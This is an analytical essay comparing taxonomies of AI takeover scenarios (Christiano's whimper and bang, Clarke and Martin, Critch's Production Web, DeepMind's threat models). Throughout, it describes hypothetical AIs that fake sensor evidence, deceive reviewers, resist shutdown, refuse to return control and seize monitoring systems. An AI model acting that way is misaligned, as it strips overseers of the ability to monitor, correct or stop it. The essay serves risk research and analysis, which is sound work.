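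Even a "slow" takeover might leave people only a few years to respond. *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* compares AI progress to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but steep. Davidson forecasts that significantly superhuman AI will arrive within a year of AI that can do every human job. Christiano guessed that his sensor story would take between 3 and 30 years from the first signs of a strange economy, with 3 as his central estimate. Kokotajlo defined a soft takeoff roughly as an Industrial Revolution that runs 10 to 100 times faster. If the original took about 80 years, his version would take between ten months and eight years. At its shortest, it would take less time than the events of the Flash Economy, a story in the fast group.

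### The sensory window

Clarke and Martin ranked four of the slow stories from least to most misaligned AIs, starting with the whimper, followed by the sensor story, the Production Web and the bang. To explain the order, they compared the training objective to a window through which an AI sees the world, or to a huge set of camera feeds. The window consists of human feedback and measures such as unemployment, inflation and approval ratings. Training selects AIs that make the view look good.

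A weak AI that cares only about evidence of safety may have to make the world safer to get that evidence. Suppose making a city safer takes 10 units of effort, and faking all the evidence takes 30. The AI will make the city safer. If it becomes better at deception and faking takes only 3 units, it will fake the evidence. Its goal hasn't changed, so people who trusted it because of its record would have been wrong to do so. Faking takes more effort when people observe more of the world, because the AI has more evidence to control.

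According to Clarke and Martin, the window through which people see the world is wide and well defined in the whimper, so the world keeps looking fairly good to them even as they lose influence. In the sensor story, the window is narrower and easier to fool. In the Production Web, the AIs maximise output or some similarly crude measure and don't seek human approval. In the bang, the AIs have goals unrelated to the training objective.

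| Story | What happens to people | Point of no return | Warning shots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whimper | Perhaps even odds that the AIs leave some people alone | Latest | Fewest and mildest |
| Sensor story | Survival much less likely | Earlier | More likely or more severe |
| Production Web | Extinction is the only likely outcome | Earlier still | Even more likely or severe |
| Bang | No estimate | Earliest | No comparison |

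The reasoning about extinction is that killing everyone would be very hard to hide when people monitor much of the world. The point of no return comes later in the whimper because the AIs must become very capable before they can take control without people seeing signs of trouble. Warning shots are rarer there because training penalises any accident that people detect, and broad monitoring detects most of them. Clarke and Martin assumed that companies would deploy AIs before they were capable enough to realise that an accident could get them shut down. They thought this plausible because companies would want to sell AIs as soon as doing so was profitable.

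A commenter objected that these boundaries are soft, and that stories near the edge might not be as definitely bad as the taxonomy makes them look. One of its authors partly agreed, saying that the whimper was the only one of their stories that might not end in extinction or something similarly terrible, and that something like modern civilisation might even continue. But the author still expected outcomes to fall into two groups, because people would either keep control of the future or lose more and more of it.

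### A policing AI in each story

Suppose a city hands its policing over to an AI. In the whimper story, developers train it on broad evidence, including reported crimes, complaints, surveys, hospital admissions and insurance claims. It prevents most burglaries and assaults, since these would show up in at least one of those sources. It also discourages complaints and hides its own failures, as Christiano's police do. It doesn't kill the residents, because hospital records and surveys would reveal the deaths. Residents feel safe for years and can't say when they lost the ability to change how the police behave.

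In the sensor story, developers train the AI to keep a city looking peaceful to human reviewers, who watch the city's cameras with the help of other AIs. An early version stages a calm street, but the reviewers catch it, add a penalty and install more cameras. Later versions behave well because they expect people to discover any trick. Eventually one version can take over all the cameras at once and stop anyone from repairing them, and it then shows peaceful streets forever, whether or not anyone still lives there.

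In the Production Web, the city pays the AI for hours of patrol, so the AI maximises them. Its only reason to deceive reviewers is to stop them from interfering. It builds more drones and charging stations, and buys electricity and land from other automated firms. Accidents are common early on, because the time a drone spends on patrol still counts if it injures a pedestrian. Once the AI and its trading partners can resist being shut down, they no longer need the residents, who use land and water that could support more patrols.

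In the bang story, the training objective could be any of these or a much better one. The AI happens to develop a desire to avoid being shut down, and it polices the city very well because a failing system would be replaced. Then a war knocks out the power grid and the national government, and the AI ignores an order to hand back control. *What failure looks like* describes a milder version of this, in which a law enforcement system resists being shut down.

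Christiano uses law enforcement as an example in both parts of his post. A police AI belongs to the whimper if it coerces citizens so that they won't complain, and to the bang if it does so to avoid being replaced, though the citizens might not notice any difference.

### How well the ordering fits

The largest problem is where Clarke and Martin place the whimper. They give it the widest and best-defined window, but Christiano's 2019 post describes crude measures, including reported crimes, profit and wealth on paper. The sensor story has a far richer window, with audits of the auditors, satellites and a hundred spare cameras for every one that someone might corrupt. If the width of the window determined the outcome, the sensor story should be the milder of the two.

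The text suggests a different explanation, that the two stories end at different points. The sensor story begins like the whimper, with AIs that pursue measurable goals and people who keep repairing the measures, but it continues until the AIs take over the measuring instruments. The whimper mostly describes the period before that, as Christiano conceded to Shulman. On this reading, the whimper's even odds of survival depend on where the story ends.

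The taxonomy may still match what Christiano had in mind. In the 2019 comments, he described AIs whose actions would keep looking acceptable on video, which implies a much wider window than a count of reported crimes. Clarke and Martin also thanked him for conversations and feedback, and later added a note that nobody had corrected their interpretations.

The ordering combines two scales, one for the quality of the training objective and one for how far the AIs' goals depart from it. From the whimper to the Production Web, the objective gets worse and the AIs faithfully adopt it. In the bang, the last step in the ordering, the AIs don't adopt the objective, so a bang could happen even if the objective were perfect. Clarke and Martin noted that the objective's quality isn't crucial in this case.

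Their argument about timing covers only part of the ordering. Let $t_R$ be the date when AIs can stop people from taking back control, and $t_S$ the date when they can also keep the view through the window looking good. The whimper and the sensor story need both abilities, while the bang needs only the first, so

$$t_{\text{bang}}=t_R\le\max(t_R,t_S)=t_{\text{sensor}}.$$

Christiano made the same point in April 2021, when he wrote that AIs with an arbitrary hidden goal would usually fail at a somewhat earlier stage because they don't have to corrupt the sensors. But the AIs in the Production Web don't have to corrupt them either. They act as soon as people can't stop them, so this argument gives no reason to expect the bang before the Production Web. It also doesn't show when a suitable crisis will occur. Clarke and Martin allowed for a version of the bang without a crisis, provided the AIs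 are capable enough to take control of a stable world.

The bang also fits badly with the trend towards more warning shots, because an AI waiting for power has reason to avoid the visible accidents that an AI caring only about patrol hours would allow. One of the taxonomy's authors acknowledged this problem in a comment. If AIs could plan far ahead from the start, the factory and its auditor in the sensor story would both foresee that someone might discover their fraud, and wait, so almost every AI might become deceptive soon after deployment, with very few warnings. The author also predicted more violence during a takeover by inner-misaligned AIs, since they don't care how things look, but added that AIs fighting people for control of the sensors might look much the same.

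Small accidents could reveal the danger in time, but the same author pointed out that they could also damage infrastructure and public trust, and leave people less able to agree on a response. For example, AI advisers could mislead politicians.

### Whether outer and inner misalignment can separate the stories

The taxonomy classifies the whimper and the bang the same way by speed and number of AIs, so they differ only in the kind of misalignment. Christiano was less confident in this distinction than Clarke and Martin were. In a comment on the sensor story, he said that he had no precise definition of outer or inner alignment and thought both were even less well defined than intent alignment. He had put "outer" in the story's title to flag its assumption that every AI's intentions would be natural extensions of its training objective, which he considered one of the least realistic parts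 of the story.

He had already blurred the line in his 2019 post, and the bang's cascade blurs it in another way. Some of the AIs in the cascade may not be seeking influence at all. They fail because the crisis has put them in conditions unlike any they met in training, which can happen without a misaligned goal. Clarke and Martin included a similar case among their variants, where AIs without coherent large-scale goals break down in a disorganised way. The story is a bang, and an inner alignment failure, because of the group of influence-seekers that people can't get rid of afterwards.

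Critch's stories raise a different doubt about classifying by misalignment, because he didn't think they were mainly about badly aligned AIs. He told the Production Web story in three versions, which differ in whether managers or engineers lose their jobs first and whether banks fall behind or automate themselves, but all three end the same way. He called such a process robust and agent-agnostic, meaning that it tends towards the same result whichever agents carry out each step. His everyday example is a group walking to a restaurant, which will still arrive if people change places or briefly wander off. He attributed the disaster in the Production Web to pressure to produce, and thought reducing that pressure could complement better alignment of each AI.

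Vanessa Kosoy and Christiano objected that the AIs in the story were plainly misaligned with their owners. Critch answered that alignment comes in degrees. He imagined an automated chief executive that regularly consults its board. The consultations slow the company down, so the board tells the executive to act without them. The executive warns that its decisions will then match the board's wishes less well, but the board insists. The executive is following instructions, and every board wishes the other boards would stop giving such instructions. Christiano considered this a standard case of misalignment, because the executive keeps the board content for now while drifting away from what the board really wants.

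Clarke and Martin classified the Production Web as an outer alignment failure, in line with Christiano's view. Their continuum allows for Critch's view that alignment is a matter of degree, but none of their three variables covers a cause that arises from how the AIs interact. This gap matters less for the 2019 stories, because the AIs in them all have undesirable goals.

The distinction has practical consequences even though the boundary is blurred. Christiano noted that adding sensors or making them harder to corrupt helps much less if AIs secretly have some other goal. Better measurement could therefore delay a whimper but do little about a bang. He also thought that a hidden goal gave researchers more chances of a technical solution.

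### Carlsmith's report

Clarke and Martin wrote that Joe Carlsmith had elaborated on the "bang" story in his report estimating the probability that misaligned AIs seek power and cause an existential catastrophe. Rohin Shah replied that the report's analysis applied to every scenario in the taxonomy, though he thought this was arguable for the multipolar ones.

One of the taxonomy's authors agreed that Carlsmith's report applied more widely, but would still have excluded the "brain in a box" scenario. The report examines how people decide to deploy dangerous AIs and how they might correct mistakes, and a sudden explosion in capability would leave no time for either. The author also quoted a passage where Carlsmith says he won't assume any of five conditions that some people think the danger requires. Shah pointed out that not assuming a condition doesn't mean assuming it is false.

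Carlsmith then confirmed Shah's reading. He had meant the analysis to cover outer and inner misalignment, one AI or many, and fast or slow takeoff, as long as the AIs end up seeking power and this causes an existential catastrophe. He had discussed deployment and warning shots partly to answer people who thought AI was dangerous only in a "brain in a box" scenario.

Carlsmith's probability therefore covers both the bang and any whimper in which AIs pursuing measurable proxies come to seek power as a means to those proxies and permanently disempower humanity. AIs can seek influence for the sake of almost any goal, including a low count of reported crimes. The original link to the bang was an easy mistake because influence-seeking defines that story.

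## The 2021 follow-up by human decisions, competitive pressure and takeover capability

In the report that became *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), Joe Carlsmith asked why anyone would deploy an AI that would seek power against their wishes. Later in September 2021, Sammy Martin, with help from Sam Clarke, published a follow-up to the taxonomy that considered this problem for all seven stories. A brain in a box takes over too quickly for the problem to arise, but the slow stories last for years. People try to correct the misaligned AIs and accidents sometimes reveal the danger, so there must be some reason people carry on anyway. Martin concluded that the slow stories assume people respond badly, instead of assuming that AI improves too fast for anyone to respond.

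In the slow stories, people also give the AIs power voluntarily, so the AIs must seem safe at first but later become dangerous. Martin suggested that the misbehaviour might be too subtle to notice in training but serious on a large scale, or might appear only over longer periods than training covers. The AIs might also hide it deliberately, as they do in the "bang" story.

### The four characteristics

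Martin compared the stories by four characteristics. *Crucial decisions* are the identifiable human choices that lead to a takeover. *Competitive pressure* is how strong the incentives are to keep deploying AI despite the danger. *Takeover capability* is what the AIs must be able to do to seize control. *Hackability* is how far people can correct AIs through short-term, case-by-case fixes, such as adding sensors or adjusting rewards.

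| Story | Crucial decisions | Competitive pressure | Takeover capability | Hackability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain in a box | Develop the AI; perhaps deploy it | Perhaps a race beforehand | Can win from almost nothing | Irrelevant, as there is no time for fixes |
| Flash Economy | Develop the AI; release or share it | Enough for initial deployment | Can win from a strong position | Perhaps fairly high, but with little time |
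| **Whimper** | Develop the AI; automate on a large scale; respond inadequately to warning signs | Incentives to keep deploying; some pressure to fix small errors | Irrelevant: "loss of control occurs without takeover" | Moderate |
| Sensor story | Same as the whimper, plus an inadequate response to small disasters | Incentives to keep deploying; significant pressure to fix small errors | Can win from a strong position | Lower than the whimper |
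| Production Web | Same as the sensor story | Strong incentives to keep deploying; no real pressure to fix small errors | Can win from a strong position | Similar to the whimper |
| **Bang** | Develop the AI; automate on a large scale; respond inadequately to warning signs and an escalating series of disasters | Strong incentives to keep deploying | Can win after some event weakens the world | Low |
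| Soft takeoff to a decisive strategic advantage | Develop the AI; concentrate research in one project with a strong lead | A race | Can win with the leading project's resources | Too low for the project's fixes to work |

Martin considered a story less plausible if it required many bad decisions. But counting decisions can understate a story's plausibility, because competitive pressure can cause several mistakes at once. Suppose a story requires three mistakes, each with a 50% chance. If the mistakes are independent, the chance of all three is 12.5%. If fear of a rival is present half the time and always causes all three, the chance is 50%.

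The characteristics also trade off against one another. If people face less competitive pressure and make better decisions, a disaster requires more capable AIs or a harder alignment problem. AIs that already run factories and fly drones need less capability to take over than an AI that starts with no such control, which would probably have to rely on persuasion or hacking.

How much less is unclear. Martin noted that Cyrus the Great once ruled just under half of humanity, and argued that someone able to conquer 45% of the world might not need to be vastly more capable to conquer all of it. The example may make conquest look too easy for an AI, since Cyrus had human armies and officials willing to serve him.

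### Losing control without a takeover

In the whimper story, people make few decisions that anyone could later identify as the mistake. Nobody makes a concerted effort to restrict heavy automation, and the AIs benefit their owners, which is enough to keep deployment going. Martin thought competitive pressure needn't be exceptional, because there are few visible disasters to discourage deployment. In *What failure looks like*, some states try to stop, but competition makes their efforts ineffective.

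Martin inferred moderate hackability from the story's ending. If fixes always worked, people would keep control. If they hardly worked, the AIs would be so misaligned that they would take over violently and kill everyone. Christiano's text supports the middle position, since fixes work for a while in it. But because Martin derived the rating from the ending, it can't also be evidence that the ending is likely.

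The list of takeovers could include the whimper, in which no AI seizes anything, because *Distinguishing AI takeover scenarios* (Clarke and Martin, 2021) had defined takeover by who ends up in charge, however that came about. Under this definition, a country could suffer a takeover by voting, one institution at a time, to let AIs with bad goals run its courts, budget and army.

The two posts are harder to reconcile on capability. In the first, the whimper's point of no return comes latest because it requires the most capable AIs. In the follow-up, Martin calls the capability needed for takeover "effectively nil". Both claims can be true if the first is about the ability to run a society so well, by the society's own measures, that it doesn't resist, and the second is about the ability to defeat a society that does.

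Even so, "nil" is too low a rating for the takeover capability that the end of the whimper story requires. The AIs in Christiano's story eventually have to defeat large attempts to fix things. If a robot takeover follows within about a year, as Christiano told Shulman it might, they need much the same abilities as the AIs in the sensor story.

### The bang and its disasters

Martin expected the bang's early failures to include violent attempts to gain power. These are harder to excuse than a factory colluding with its auditor, so the bang requires people to neglect the danger more seriously than they do in the whimper, and to have strong incentives to keep deploying AI. He rated hackability low because the story assumes that training strongly favours power-seeking, and small changes to the training won't fix that.

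The AIs can win with less capability than in the sensor story because they act when a crisis has already weakened society. Martin added that a crisis gives them a Schelling point, an obvious moment to act together without agreeing on one first. Christiano's version needs no such coordination. His "bloodless revolutions" don't fit the row either, because an army can quietly stop obeying orders without a weakening event. In that version, as in the whimper, people have already handed over most of what the AIs need.

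The "escalating series of disasters" departs further from the original. Christiano's AIs sometimes fail catastrophically, but he doesn't say the failures get worse, and he warns that there may be no medium-sized ones. Without escalating disasters, people don't need an extraordinary incentive to keep deploying AI, so Martin loses his main reason for assuming strong competitive pressure.

### Fixes that work until they don't

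Martin argued that hackability has a U-shaped effect on how well things turn out. If fixes work at every level of capability, people can patch their way to safe AI. If fixes never work, early accidents will keep happening, and people may slow down until they have a proper solution. The most dangerous case is between the two, where each fix solves the immediate problem and gives people the confidence to deploy more AIs, until the AIs become too capable to fix.

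A simple model shows why the middle is worse. Let $c_d$ be the lowest capability at which AIs can stop people from shutting them down, and $c_f$ the highest at which fixes still work. People can see failures they can't fix, and still do something about them, only at levels between the two:

$$c_f < c < c_d.$$

Suppose AIs can resist shutdown from level 8 onward. If fixes stop working after level 2, people get warnings from levels 3 to 7. If fixes work up to level 7, the first AI that people can't fix is also the first that they can't switch off. Better short-term fixes would then remove all the warnings without preventing the catastrophe.

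Martin thought outer alignment was heading for this middle case, because the best workable method he knew was to train AIs to make the world look good to human judges, perhaps with AI assistance. He also thought a luckier outcome was possible, in which the methods that produce the most capable AIs happen to be easy to correct.

He was less sure how common inner misalignment would be. But he wrote that if AIs can appear aligned without being very competent, inner misalignment also leads to the middle case, since people would keep patching and deploying AIs until the AIs turned on them. This conflicts with his low hackability rating for the bang. The conflict arises because hackability covers both whether fixes appear to work and whether they do. Fixes in the bang can remove every visible fault without removing the AIs' desire for influence, so the bang can look as hackable as the whimper to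 the people deciding whether to deploy.

### How much pressure the sensor story needs

The two posts also differ on how much competitive pressure is behind the sensor story, which falls between the whimper and the bang. In the first, Clarke and Martin say the story probably needs somewhat more pressure than the whimper, or faster AI progress, because people see more accidents and still don't stop. In the follow-up, Martin says it assumes less pressure than the whimper, because people coordinate much more on repairs.

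These arguments are about different choices, since a company may be under great pressure to keep using AIs but little pressure to skip an audit. Martin's table partly separates the two by listing incentives to deploy alongside pressure to fix errors, but his discussion treats more repair work as a sign of weaker competition overall.

Christiano's text supports the first post on deployment. In his story, the American defence establishment fears that falling even a few years behind China would make the US irrelevant, and nobody can shut down the automated economy alone without accepting military defeat. People agree on surveillance, regulations and treaties, but they strongly prefer measures that don't make their country less competitive, so they cooperate on repairs while competition discourages them from stopping. More accidents would still mean that deployment required more pressure than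 in the whimper, unless the repairs reassured people enough to offset their alarm.

### Nuclear weapons and climate change

Martin gave several reasons to expect strong pressure, most of which resemble Clarke's lock-in mechanisms. He added that investors anticipating profits might make AI developers extremely rich before their systems did any useful work. The developers could then spend that money weakening regulation in advance.

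To judge whether people would keep deploying AI after repeated warnings, he compared it with two older technologies. The optimistic comparison was with nuclear weapons. He imagined a history in which the United States and the Soviet Union used them in every war where they offered a temporary advantage, and destroyed the world in the 1950s. People didn't behave like that, so perhaps they wouldn't keep deploying AI through worsening disasters either. Richard Ngo had similarly argued that an unprecedented harm should attract unprecedented support for preventing it.

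Martin also cited Anders Sandberg, who finds the Cold War's many nuclear near misses oddly reassuring. If near misses often led to wars that killed everyone, people alive today should find very few of them from the years when arsenals were largest. The record shows roughly the opposite, which suggests that something usually stops such crises from escalating.

The nuclear comparison works only if a smaller version of the disaster has already happened, the harm follows soon after the decision, and people know beforehand that the decision would be catastrophic. Carlsmith thought it plausible that AIs would cause increasingly serious harm, such as stealing money or seizing infrastructure, and that people would contain and correct it each time.

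Climate change is the pessimistic comparison. Scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896, governments began to give it high-level attention in the late 1960s, and a scientific consensus started to form in the 1980s, yet emissions kept rising. Carlsmith attributed this to the fact that emitters don't bear most of the harm from their emissions. Someone who deploys a risky AI could likewise keep the profit while everyone shares the danger.

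He pointed out that emitters suffer little personally and only after a long delay, whereas an AI disaster could quickly harm the people who caused it. Companies also have commercial reasons for caution. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith cites the crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX, which cost the company about $20 billion directly and tens of billions more in cancelled orders. But a single deployment may add very little risk, so each decision can look reasonable. If 1,000 deployments each carried an independent 0.1% risk of catastrophe, the combined risk would be about 63%.

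The climate comparison suits the whimper well because the benefits come first, the harm is spread across society, and people can reasonably disagree about whether things are getting worse. Martin's version of the bang is closer to the nuclear case, since violent failures are visible and quickly hurt people, which makes continued deployment harder to believe. Christiano's version may satisfy none of the nuclear conditions. An automated corporation that steals its owners' money isn't a small version of a society-wide cascade, and nobody can be certain from AIs' good behavior what will happen later.

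*Will there be warning shots?*, an essay on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, adds that people may get used to warnings that come gradually. Each escape attempt would be only slightly more competent than the last, so it would hardly count as news. This weakens the nuclear comparison even if the disasters do escalate, because the atomic bombings of Japan were sudden and unmistakable.

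### New stories from the same characteristics

Martin invented several stories by changing the four characteristics. In one, takeover requires so little capability that an AI barely ahead of its rivals succeeds through a single ability, such as exceptional skill at manipulation. In another, called Automated War, countries give AIs control of their armies. The AIs represent their operators' goals well but misjudge one another and their own chances of winning, and they commit to wars that nobody can call off. In Failed Production Web, commercial AIs constantly defraud each other and eventually start a physical war that kills people as a side effect. Both wars could resemble the final days of the bang, but the AIs needn't have learned to seek influence.

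Compounding Disasters is the closest of these stories to the bang. Martin set competitive pressure very high and hackability very low, and made the human decisions very incompetent. The AIs pursue tolerable proxies, as in the sensor story, but their early failures do serious damage. An AI adviser misleads a government into terrible policies and destroys public trust, or autonomous weapons attack cities before anyone can stop them. These disasters eventually weaken society so much that AIs less capable than those in the bang can take over.

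Martin says that alignment in this story might be easy to hack, but the damage is so great that nobody tries. This contradicts the very low hackability he started with, and shows that a bad response can be enough to cause catastrophe even when the technical problem is fairly easy. In Compounding Disasters, the AIs also cause the crisis that lets them win. Christiano's bang can begin with a natural disaster after years of nearly faultless service from the AIs, so the "escalating series of disasters" in Martin's bang row describes this new story better than the one from 2019.

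## Classifications by technical cause and path to catastrophe, 2021–2022

In December 2021, three months after Clarke and Martin's taxonomy, two new classifications grouped AI catastrophes mainly by their causes. A team at DeepMind published a third in November 2022. Speed doesn't define a category in any of them, and the number of AIs defines one only indirectly.

Neel Nanda, who had just joined Anthropic to study what happens inside AI models, wrote *My Overview of the AI Alignment Landscape* for people who wanted to know what alignment researchers do and why. He organised part of it around threat models, specific stories about how AI could cause an existential catastrophe. Researchers use them to decide which problems to work on. Nanda chose the three he considered most prominent and called the division entirely his personal take.

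Nanda's first class is power-seeking AI, the classic argument that an AI with the wrong goals will gather resources and avoid being switched off, because this helps with almost any goal. The second, "you get what you measure", comes directly from the whimper story. The third is a breakdown of human cooperation caused by AI. The bang would fit under power-seeking, where Nanda includes inner misalignment as an especially worrying special case, but it has no class of its own.

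Nanda began his argument for the second class by noting that societies already correct bad proxies. Profit is a poor measure of how much good a company does, but taxes and pollution laws repair some of the damage. He thought this correction might fail for AI because the technology moves too fast, people can't see what it is doing, or they have come to depend on it. Smoking illustrates the second problem, since people were slow to discourage it when the link to lung cancer was noisy and took decades to appear. Nanda was unsure whether such failures would be an existential catastrophe, because AIs might ruin the atmosphere or the water supply, lock in mediocre values forever, or do harm that people eventually repair.

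He distinguished this class from failures of cooperation by asking whether the AIs care about the damage. In "you get what you measure", they cause damage because doing so helps them reach their goals and nobody made them care about the harm. In a cooperation failure, each AI may care somewhat but contributes only a small share of the harm, as a country does when it burns fossil fuels. Christiano's whimper story has some features of both classes, since a state that tries to slow down falls behind its rivals.

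Nanda also noted that "you get what you measure" had narrowly come first in the 2020 survey. One reader said he discounted such leads because the scenario looks more like ordinary life, which makes it easier to believe.

### Whether the whimper needs power-seeking

A commenter asked why Nanda had separated the first two classes so sharply, since an AI trained on a bad proxy could behave well and later turn on people, just as an AI with a hidden goal could. The commenter knew of no prominent version of the measurement story without something like this. In Part I of Christiano's post, the optimisers end up opposing any large repair, and in his later sensor story they break into the sensors.

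Nanda had referred readers to Clarke's five lock-in mechanisms to explain how the damage could become permanent. The commenter replied that a mechanism would justify a separate class only if it turned misaligned AI into an existential catastrophe and worked even if the AIs didn't seek power. None of the five seemed to do both.

| Clarke's mechanism | The commenter's answer |
|---|---|
| Short-term incentives and collective action | Without power-seeking AIs, there is no reason for these problems to be much worse in hundreds of years than they are now |
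| Regulatory capture | The danger comes from companies with bad values, so making AIs do what their developers intend isn't the obvious remedy |
| Ambiguity about whether things are going badly | The same answer as for short-term incentives |
| Dependency and deskilling | People can depend on AI safely if they can still find and fix its faults |
| Opposition from the AIs | This could work, but only because the AIs seek power |

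On dependency, Nanda had asked readers to imagine how hard it would be to ban social media. The commenter thought repairing social media was a better comparison, and that didn't seem so hard. YouTube's recommendation algorithm started out maximising clicks, and YouTube later changed it to learn from human feedback.

This is the weakest of the five answers. It assumes people can still identify the faults, an ability they lose in the whimper story. YouTube could see what was wrong with clicks, and it replaced them with another proxy. Christiano's story contains years of successful repairs like this. The commenter also considered the mechanisms one at a time, although they might reinforce one another. If people only suspect something is wrong, and acting on the suspicion would mean doing without doctors or electricity for a while, they may put off acting for a very long time.

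But these replies only show that a bad situation could last. An existential catastrophe has to last more or less forever, and AIs that don't seek power wouldn't resist once somebody worked out what to do. It is hard to see what would prevent a recovery over several centuries, so the commenter's main point still holds.

Christiano agreed, and it was in his reply to this commenter that he clarified that such catastrophes are a kind of misaligned power-seeking. He also described a smaller harm there. AIs that learn only from quick feedback may be little help with problems such as improving governance, where results take years to appear. He compared this to the failures of the education system and called it a missed opportunity, not an existential risk in itself.

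The argument is about how the damage becomes permanent. The whimper and the bang can still differ in why the AIs go wrong, which the argument doesn't settle.

### The causal model

*Modeling Failure Modes of High-Level Machine Intelligence*, also from December 2021, is part of a project that maps the hypotheses in debates about AI risk and how they affect one another. Its final outcomes are points of no return, because the project team thought a catastrophe could unfold from that point in too many ways to model.

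The outcomes divide according to whether anyone gains a decisive strategic advantage. If a misaligned AI, or a coalition of AIs and perhaps humans, gains one, the result is "Catastrophically Misaligned HLMI" (high-level machine intelligence). If nobody does, but AIs gain influence gradually and in many places, the result is "Loss of Control". Both of Christiano's stories belong to "Loss of Control" and are named with phrases from his post. The whimper is "Slow-rolling Catastrophe" and the bang is "Correlated Automation Failure". A third outcome in the group, "Extreme Moloch", needs no misaligned AI. In it, AIs help people get what they want, but competition between people destroys most of what they value.

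The conditions for the two stories are easy to compare in symbols. Let $D$ mean that somebody gains a decisive strategic advantage, $M$ that the AIs are misaligned, $E$ that society depends on them, $P$ that their proxies diverge disastrously from what people want, and $S$ that they seek influence. With $\lnot$ for "not" and $\land$ for "and", the model is roughly

$$\text{whimper}=\lnot D\land M\land E\land P,\qquad \text{bang}=\lnot D\land M\land E\land S.$$

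The team warned that its diagram was more black-and-white than it thought justified. These formulas are even cruder, but they show that the stories share three out of four conditions. Dependence is one of them because without it people could pull the plug, or recover after a collapse. Since $P$ and $S$ can both be true, one future can contain both stories, as Christiano intended.

The commenter on Nanda's work argued that the whimper can't become permanent unless the AIs seek power. If so, the whimper needs $S$ as well as $P$, because the model counts an AI as influence-seeking even if it wants influence only as a means to something else. Every whimper then meets all the conditions for the bang, which makes it a special case of the bang, not just of power-seeking in general.

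The model's definition of influence-seeking is also odd because it covers AIs that get better at manipulating people, or that acquire resources in order to manipulate them. This is close to the reading in Vox that Christiano had already rejected.

It is also unclear whether the bang always belongs under loss of control. The model's version of the bang includes any case in which misaligned AIs "collectively take power from humans", but the model also allows a coalition of AIs to hold a decisive strategic advantage. If the AIs all defect together at a moment they have chosen, as Hubinger imagined, they look very much like a coalition, and the case moves to the decisive strategic advantage half of the model. It stays under loss of control if each AI acts for itself after a shock. The classification could therefore depend on how alike the AIs are, although similarity isn't one of the model's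 conditions.

A nonviolent takeover can also fall outside "Loss of Control". The team assumed that a project producing more than half of the world's output would already have taken over most of the world. A project that starts with 1% of world output and doubles in size every three months, while everyone else's output stays constant, would pass the halfway mark after about 20 months. If its lead over its rivals is longer than that, it gains a decisive strategic advantage without violence. People living through those months might find it hard to distinguish this takeover from the "whimper" failure.

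In this model, rapid progress makes Christiano's stories more likely by giving people less time to notice and correct misbehaviour, and faster economic growth does so by making society more dependent on AI. But faster growth also widens the leading project's advantage, which makes a takeover by that project more likely and both stories less likely. The model as described doesn't specify which effect is larger.

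The team listed two omissions that matter for the whimper. The model leaves out the possibility of recovering from a temporary loss of control, and worlds in which some AIs are aligned and others aren't. Shulman's 2019 objection to the whimper was about a world of the second kind.

### DeepMind's two causes and two paths

*Clarifying AI X-risk* separates the two stories more than the other taxonomies do. DeepMind's AGI safety team posted it in November 2022 along with *Threat Model Literature Review*, which summarises ten threat models. The team sorted the threat models by the technical cause of the danger and by the path from that cause to an existential catastrophe.

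One cause is specification gaming, which requires bad feedback on the training data. The team called feedback good if it rewards exactly the outputs that a competent, well-motivated AI would choose. The other cause is goal misgeneralisation, in which an AI meets conditions unlike those in training and competently pursues the wrong goal, rather than simply breaking down.

Google DeepMind (2025), which still uses both terms, gives the example of an AI that books cinema tickets by hacking into the ticketing system and taking seats that are already occupied. This would be specification gaming if training rewarded the AI for getting seats by any means. It would be goal misgeneralisation if every system in training was secure, so that the AI could earn rewards only by booking honestly, but it then hacked the first insecure system it met.

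The two causes resemble outer and inner misalignment, but a threat model can have both. The team acknowledged as a drawback that its definition counts a failure as specification gaming if even one reward among a huge number was bad, whether or not that reward made a difference. A commenter raised the deeper problem that whether feedback can be gamed depends on the AI as well as on the feedback, since any feedback depends on observations, which a sufficiently powerful AI could fake. One team member agreed that no real process could reward good behaviour in every possible situation, but thought this was too strict a standard to aim for.

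The first path is misaligned power-seeking, in which an AI with unintended goals seeks power because power gives it more options. The second is the interaction of multiple systems. The team expected many AIs in every realistic case, so a case belongs to this path only if the danger comes from complicated interactions between systems that people depend on heavily and can't easily stop or replace.

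| Technical cause | Path: misaligned power-seeking | Path: interaction of multiple systems |
|---|---|---|
| Specification gaming | One threat model | **Whimper**; Critch's Production Web |
| Goal misgeneralisation | Two threat models | None found |
| Both | **Bang**; four other threat models, including Carlsmith's | None found |

*Threat Model Literature Review*'s summary of the whimper emphasises that people's ability to write good proxies keeps falling further behind the AIs, which is specification gaming on a large scale. The bang starts the same way, but the AIs also develop goals of their own, which would explain why it has both causes. The team noted that the threat models with both causes would still hold if one were absent, so the bang doesn't depend on its bad proxies.

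The review also interprets "failure" in the bang's cascade, which Christiano left vague, as an AI intentionally doing something people don't want. This excludes AIs that are merely confused by unfamiliar conditions. Classifying the bang as goal misgeneralisation requires this reading, but the 2019 post also allows for systems that fail without intending anything.

### Could the stories trade places?

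The bang seems to fit the definition of the second path quite well, since people depend on the AIs, can't switch them off, and watch one failure set off the next. The DeepMind team pointed out that nobody had described goal misgeneralisation leading to catastrophe through the interaction of multiple systems, and said it would be interesting to see such a story. The bang is arguably an example. Clarke and Martin had classified it as a story about many AIs with inner misalignment, which is close to that combination.

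The team's choice is still defensible, because the group of influence-seekers left at the end makes the bang irreversible, and the interactions only give them their opportunity. But the same reasoning would also put the whimper under misaligned power-seeking if its optimisers collectively oppose repairs and power-seeking locks in the damage, as Christiano said in his reply about Nanda's classes. The text of the 2019 post could support either path for either story. The team acknowledged that it hadn't analysed the multiple-systems cases very much.

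DeepMind's team also looked for a threat model its own members found plausible, by asking what would most likely have happened if misaligned AI had caused an existential catastrophe. Their answer has the same causes and path as the bang. They thought AGI wouldn't need many more fundamental innovations, and they expected the danger to come from a misaligned consequentialist, an AI that chooses actions for their expected results.

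The closest existing threat model was Ajeya Cotra's. In her story, a single company trains one model, called Alex, with human feedback on a wide range of tasks. Alex learns how its evaluators think and appears aligned because this earns more reward. The company then deploys many copies of Alex to do research, and the copies try to overthrow humans. As in the bang, the AIs are deceptive, but no war or natural disaster triggers the takeover, and all the AIs are copies of one model. Cotra's story and the bang are still the same type because the classification doesn't depend on those differences. One team member later still endorsed the categories, but was unsure whether large language models would become goal-directed enough for the deceptive part.

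### Deception without a plan

A critic in the comments thought the team had chosen the wrong story, and that the whimper was more likely by default because it needs fewer assumptions. The critic argued that training on human feedback already rewards an AI for fooling the people who give the feedback, so the AI doesn't have to work out that deception will help it gain power.
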